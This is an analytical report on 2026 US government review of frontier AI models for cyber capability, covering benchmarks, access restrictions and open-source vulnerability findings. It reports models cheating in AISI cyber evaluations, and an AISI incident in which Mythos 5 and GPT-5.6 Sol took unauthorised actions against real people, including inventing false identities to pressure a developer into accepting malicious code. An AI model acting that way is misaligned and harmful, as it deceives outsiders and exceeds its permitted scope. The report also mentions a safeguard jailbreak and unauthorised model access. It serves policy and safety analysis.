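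The government and OpenAI judged the danger of Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, by different standards, so their descriptions of it are compatible. The government compared Sol with Mythos, while OpenAI measured it against "Critical", a higher threshold in its own safety policy. OpenAI agreed that Sol was its strongest model for cybersecurity and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, but placed it below "Critical". In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

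Marginal risk is a better guide than either. Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June, so an open launch of Sol would probably have given attackers something new, unless Schneier is right that people could already get similar results from cheaper models with cleverer prompting. The case for holding back Terra, the middle model, is much weaker, because OpenAI described it as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already in use, at half the price. OpenAI gave no separate reason for putting Terra in the restricted preview. Officials may have asked for this, or the company may have wanted to launch the three models together.

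Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI carried out the evaluation and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day, 13 days after the preview began. It isn't clear what the tests found, or whether OpenAI had to change anything to pass. The short delay could mean that officials examined the model properly and were satisfied, or that the review was a formality.

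### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

Section 2 of the June order had also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies scan the same software with similar models, its maintainers get the same report many times, mixed in with false alarms, and can't tell what to fix first. A clearinghouse divides up the scanning, checks that flaws are real, ranks them and passes on the patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle, and the announcement covers only this kind of work.

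CNBC gave a quite different account the same week, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the most capable models. Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak, a similar programme, would need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of this. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

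The first of these claims doesn't depend on anonymous sources. In June, Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations that he could change at any time, and OpenAI had described sending in its customers' names. The official's denial doesn't quite contradict the claim, because approving a list of partners is different from approving a release. Gold Eagle's part is less certain, because the only source for it is one unnamed person, and the June order deals with the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections.

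Foreign users had the most to lose from the change. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was keeping allied countries away from the most powerful models, and that Commerce could still withdraw access after lifting its controls on Anthropic. In the United States, review before release was becoming routine. On 21 July Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Google was the third large developer in two months to go through some form of review, and the framework was still unfinished.

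### The framework outsiders can't read

The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a wider group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Firms that were not invited learned nothing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

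Trump's order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the administration could have published the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which doesn't explain why the administration withheld it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

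Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Scoop*. During the 30 days, the framework limits which employees can use the model. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who opens it. Officials from several parts of the government share responsibility for the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense, since safeguards added after a test could make its results obsolete.

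By August, the definition of a covered frontier model had changed from the one in the June order. It now meant a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the people briefed on it said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Suppose a company trains a model that is slightly worse than GPT-5.6 at hacking but better than anything on sale at laboratory biology. The June order is fairly clear that the model is covered if it passes the cyber threshold. Under the August wording, the company would have to ask whether its model was covered, because it couldn't tell from the information it had been given.

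The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported the exemption for Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The June order had not called for the exemption. If danger alone had determined the scope, open models would have been the first to need a review, because their release is the hardest to undo.

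There are practical arguments for the exemption. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not reach their makers, so it would slow down only the American ones. Open models are also usually less advanced. CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open and foreign models trail the American frontier by four to seven months. While that gap lasts, most open models wouldn't count as state of the art anyway, so the exemption changes little. It starts to matter when an open model catches up, which is when one would want a review. Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Axios's sources did not say whether this influenced the decision.

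On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but warned that sharing rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about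 it, starting with which models it covers.

### How voluntary the review is

Whether government review is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Critics with quite different politics argue that it is not voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order set up involuntary licensing in practice, and cites the Fable 5 shutdown and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic and will read the next request as a threat.

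OpenAI's behaviour supports this. It had planned an open launch and publicly called the restriction bad, but it restricted the model anyway, probably because it expected a refusal to have bad consequences. It may also have had reasons other than fear of an export order. OpenAI had begun working with officials before the action against Anthropic, and any company that hopes to influence future rules has reasons to be agreeable. Google may have been quite willing to share its cyber model early.

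Anthropic's case supports the critics' argument less well than they suggest. By Sacks's account, Amodei refused a request to fix or withdraw a model already on sale. Anthropic had told the government about the launch and let official testers attack the safeguards. It had not declined a review before release. Other developers may find this more worrying than a punishment for refusing review, since taking part did not protect the company. The clearest test of the critics' argument would be a developer that declined the review, released a model of this class and suffered nothing for it, but there is no known example.

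The review is legally voluntary, but the companies with the strongest models have had good reason to treat it as compulsory. Calling it "licensing" makes it sound more orderly than it is. Applicants for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against it, but developers in the review have none of these assurances. Just Security expected the courts to stop any permit scheme without a statute behind it, but when a company agrees to a request, there is no government decision for a court to strike down.

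A bad procedure can still respond to a real danger. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the public cannot tell whether the action was legitimate. It gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

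### The autumn of 2026

Trump's own statements varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with a group of AI executives that included Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Musk and Huang. Trump now wanted federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

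*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and a committee of the board oversees them all. The accord creates no legal duties and gives the government no part in deciding whether to release a model. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, which is hard to reconcile with officials going through lists of customers.

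The concerns had also changed since June, when officials worried about what criminals and foreign states would do with a model. The accord added a promise that models would not break into systems in ways nobody intended, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models did something similar during tests. Reviewing who gets access does little about this risk, because it arises inside the developer's company before anyone else has the model.

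On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of the leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, whose council Sacks co-chairs. The White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

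In early November, Reuters reported, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks can just about be reconciled as a preference for informal control over written rules, which is also how the administration had acted since June. In the summer, CyberScoop asked Jordan Rae Kelly, a White House cybersecurity official in Trump's first term, whether the administration had been clear. She said no, and added that clarity was hard to achieve here. In early December the task force had more than two months left.

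### Britain and China

The British and Chinese governments have made strong statements about AI in general, but not about the release of a particular model. On 30 November, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction and called for an international agreement that humans must stay in control. In China, an essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

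Neither Britain nor China is known to have made a developer withhold or withdraw a frontier model because it was too dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, but mainly to control what they tell people. Both countries also endorsed non-binding G20 principles, backed by the United States, that favour light regulation.

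## What capability tests show about the danger

Lutnick gave no technical reasons for his order and the government's benchmark is secret, so the best public evidence on how dangerous the models were comes from published tests. Most of these tests concern Mythos Preview, which outside organisations had been using since April. They measure two skills that people often confuse. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a mistake in a program, such as a place where it accepts more data than it has room for. Developing an exploit means working out an input that lets an attacker take advantage of the mistake, ideally to run any code they choose on the victim's machine. Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at developing exploits, but it is much less clear that it was far ahead at finding vulnerabilities.

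### Writing exploits

Anthropic tested whether two of its models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had then fixed them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control in another 29 cases.

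The team also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-step scale. The bottom step is an ordinary crash, and the top step lets the attacker decide what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at the third step. Mythos Preview reached the top step in ten fully patched programs.

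Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself, and published the results on the day it announced the model. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched then, so outsiders could check very few of them. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of several findings, which will let readers confirm later that it had them in April. It also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's bug reports, and in 89% of cases they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

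Academic researchers have since built harder tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 real flaws, all since fixed, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A program scores each attempt on 16 abilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code. Cheng and colleagues reported in May that Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model reached it on two, with the help of proprietary software built around it, and the remaining models on none. Anthropic ran the Claude models here too, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

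ExploitGym, from researchers at Berkeley and several other institutions, tests AI models on 898 software flaws that have already been fixed, including some in the Linux kernel. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview ran unauthorised code using the intended flaw 157 times, and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The researchers had switched off some standard defences, so these counts don't apply to a well-protected computer.

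Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no model to sell, which makes its results more persuasive. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a small system and fetch a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. In the other test, called The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

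Soon afterwards AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level to Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts GPT-5.5's score on the expert tasks at 71.4%. This made Anthropic's caution look excessive, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public.

The likely explanation is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some early comparisons used an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners was much stronger. Several of the tests had also become too easy to separate the two models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's results for a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network,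 Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. An attacker with Mythos Preview in April would have had exploit skills expected around November on the earlier trend.

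Mythos 5 improved only a little on Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on the security firm Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale.

### Finding flaws with cheaper models

Anthropic searched for flaws on an unusual scale, so its long list of discoveries doesn't prove that its model was unusually good at finding them. Its search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Epoch AI thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

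Results from the code library curl support that view. Its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl may simply have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

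The best-known attempt to match Mythos Preview with cheaper models is Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works for AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so he had a commercial reason to play down Anthropic's model. He gave eight smaller models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest costs $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of what Glasswing partners pay for input to Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD bug was harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it, but a third model described the code as "robust".

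One objection is that Fort had already done much of the work for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he told them which code to read and gave them hints about what to look for. In a large project, picking the right function out of many thousands is a big part of finding a flaw. Fort himself wrote that his experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

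A reader found a second problem when one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. Every model found the flaw in the broken code every time, but only one passed the repaired code every time, and three wrongly flagged it every time. A model that flags both versions may be flagging any code that looks risky. If it did that across a project with 10,000 functions, the maintainers would get more false reports than they could check.

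But Mythos Preview also had help. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with those a Claude model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, and had another copy weed out the trivial reports. Each copy still had to find the faulty function, but within a single file rather than a whole operating system.

AISLE later built a simple tool that scans an entire codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with a model as small as the cheapest one in Fort's test. AISLE knew about the flaw when it built the tool, but hindsight can't explain the new FreeBSD bugs the tool also found, which the maintainers confirmed.

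Cheap models with good software around them can therefore do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. This supports Schneier's claim that smaller models can match Mythos at finding flaws, but there is much less evidence for his claim that they can match it at writing exploits. Fort's models sketched ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, some of them plausible, but he did not test whether the sketches worked.

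### The claim that Chinese models had caught up

At the end of June, while the administration was restricting GPT-5.6, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations showed Chinese systems had "already caught up" with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back American models would have achieved very little. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) names the evaluators as Semgrep and Graphistry, which sell security software. Both tested GLM-5.2, whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's order.

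Semgrep looked at one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a private record to any user who asks for it by number. It used a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that get reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program contains 20 flaws and a model reports ten, of which six are real, its precision is 60%, its recall is 30% and its F1 score is 40%. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports an F1 score of 39% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%.

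These figures depend heavily on the software around the model. When Semgrep put GPT-5.5 inside its own product, which directs the model to the relevant code, the score rose from 20% to 61%. A ranking that can change this much with the software is a poor guide to the models themselves. Despite the title, Semgrep did not test Mythos, and it warned that its result was "one task, one dataset, one run".

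Graphistry's evaluation had similar results. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, matching some proprietary setups, while Claude Opus inside Graphistry's own product solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Axios described the two evaluations as covering security investigation and finding flaws. Neither company compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on writing exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest.

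CAISI did make that comparison. Officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports, but in July it published assessments of two Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes American models for reference, so it is a rare source of US government test scores for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Access in July 2026 | ExploitBench | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
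| Mythos Preview | Approved partners | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The ExploitBench column shows the share of the steps towards a full exploit that each model completed, and the last column shows the share of 285 hacking exercises it solved. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview in the exercises is small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 was far behind on exploits, and CAISI judged its cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

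But CAISI had switched off the developers' filters on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers use GPT-5.5 with the filters on, so they get less capability than the 40.7% figure suggests. GLM-5.2's users get its full capability. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on an exploit. The gap between what attackers could get from public American models and from GLM-5.2 was therefore smaller than the table shows.

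CAISI also estimates how many months one model trails another. It treats the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions, a technique called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. In May, CAISI (2026) used this method to place another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind American models on a mix of subjects that included cybersecurity. On CAISI's scale, 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek's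 model has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included non-public tests, which developers can't train for.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured cyber skills alone and found a shorter lag. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. But AISI got these figures by matching the open models with American models released before Mythos Preview. It warned that the figures don't predict how long open models will need to repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

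Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at individual techniques but could not sustain a long attack and solved none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios.

A newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, got further. The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

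So Chinese models had not caught up. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3.

### Anthropic's retest of Amazon's findings

The June order concerned what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 despite its safeguards, which is narrower than what any benchmark measures. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that "pose a national security threat". Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published a very different account on 30 June.

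Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. It also tested whether eight models (five versions of Claude, two of GPT, and Kimi K2.7) could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. All eight did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

If the retest is right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk, since anyone could have got the same results from models already available. Amazon later wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the most important purpose of such guardrails is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Finding flaws that several weaker models can also find does not seem to be research of that kind.

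But Anthropic ran the retest and published it while trying to restore its reputation. Its post omits the prompts, the number of attempts and how much each model knew about the flaws beforehand, so the objection to Fort's experiment could apply here too. Anthropic had an interest in stressing how far other models lagged behind Mythos Preview in April, and how much they could do in June. Both claims can be true, because the April claim was about difficult exploits and Amazon's example was an easy one. The retest also covers only what Amazon reported, so it can't rule out that a more determined user of the same technique would have got something worse.

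Anthropic's description of its safeguards makes the mild reading plausible. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may only unlock requests within this margin, or it may unlock one harmful ability or a whole class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the mildest group. It is also drafting a severity scale with other companies. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, and the others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

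There is little evidence of how strong the safeguards are. The new filter's success rate of over 99% applies only to Amazon's technique. CAISI published charts of how often GLM-5.2 complied with harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, but its favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic relayed it, included no figures.

The benchmark scores for Mythos also can't settle how dangerous Fable 5 was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured without the filters describes a model the public can't access, while a score measured with them goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

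### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

All these cyber tests score a model working alone, so they don't measure how much it would help a human attacker. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, who say Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and nobody gave a similar group an older model for comparison.

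*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, randomly divided into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models.

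The result suggests that high test scores alone don't show that a model is dangerous, because the models of the time already did well on written biology tests. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because Mythos Preview can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to handle the cells and liquids, however good the advice. The models in the trial were also about a year older than the ones the government restricted, and none was a specialised biology model such as GPT-Rosalind.

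### Defended networks, combined tools and newer models

AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access. AISI also found some cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is.

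Other features of the tests make the models look weaker. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap. A well-funded state could use far more tokens.

An accident in July gave some idea of what a model might do outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models under deliberately permissive conditions, with their filters off and access to the open internet. Some of the models began to act against real people and organisations. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented false identities and pressed a developer to accept malicious code. No benchmark had measured whether models would act against outsiders,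 and limiting who can use a model does little to prevent it.

Tests of one model at a time can also set the baseline too low, because attackers can combine tools. The German security firm SRLabs gave a small model on a laptop carefully designed supporting software. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that the model produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on a financial app and a voting app. The number of findings doesn't measure how serious they were. Combining tools therefore raises the baseline but may not close the gap with Mythos, which the same kind of software would presumably improve too.

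Test results also go out of date quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym by Z.ai's own tests, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, and Epoch AI had already warned that it was probably too easy to separate the best models. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* found that the latest challengers, including GLM-5.3, were close to the frontier but not level with it.

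Z.ai withheld its model's weights for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking skills, and it used that time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can remove those safeguards.

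## What happened after models were withheld or released

By November 2026, seven months had passed since Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Events in that period offer evidence that test scores can't about whether people with early access to these models used it well, and whether anyone did harm with them. Much more is known about defenders than about attackers, because attackers don't publish their results.

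### What the Glasswing partners found

On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but it fixed all 271 flaws in a widely used browser.

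Outsiders can't check most of the partners' other results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch their own products, the repairs never appear in Anthropic's public figures. The project may therefore have done much more good than those figures show.

### The repair backlog

The public figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94.2% of those were real. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 217 flaws as fixed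 and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

Poireault's figures come from VulnCheck, a security firm that sells vulnerability data. The firm's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure". But VulnCheck compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody had yet reviewed. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, including the 217. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details for a while after a patch, to give users time to update.

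VulnCheck also misread the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice. Better evidence that others were finding the same flaws is that maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

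By Anthropic's own count in May, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists for security developers, has a copy of the figures from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
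| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled.

People have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) admitted that the company's own reviewers couldn't keep up either. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves, which moves some of the work onto them. By November, the curl project had rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six as minor flaws. It was still assessing the other nine.

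Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude far more often than the maintainers did, perhaps because the contractors judged the flaw itself, while maintainers know how people use the software.

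AI can write patches too, with mixed results. Anthropic said companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, which they could change without a volunteer's approval. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two frontier models on six complex vulnerabilities and found few complete repairs. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved.

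Withholding Mythos Preview gave open-source maintainers time to fix flaws, but they could use only part of it. In November, thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported were not known to have been fixed, and anyone who obtained a comparable model then could have looked for them.

### Uninvited users

A small group on the chat service Discord got around the restriction on the first day by guessing Mythos Preview's web address and getting in through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used leaked information about the company's habits to make its guess. About two weeks later, the group still had access and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

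The break-in gave a few unapproved people access to the model, and nothing terrible came of it. They had no wish to attack anyone, though, so this doesn't show what criminals would do. The ease of the break-in is more worrying, since spies could have tried the same thing and would have kept quiet about it.

### Exploited flaws in 2026

Publicly known software flaws get identifiers called CVE numbers. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones for the year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another organisation's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching and says attackers have exploited 1,363 of the flaws, or about 1.4%.

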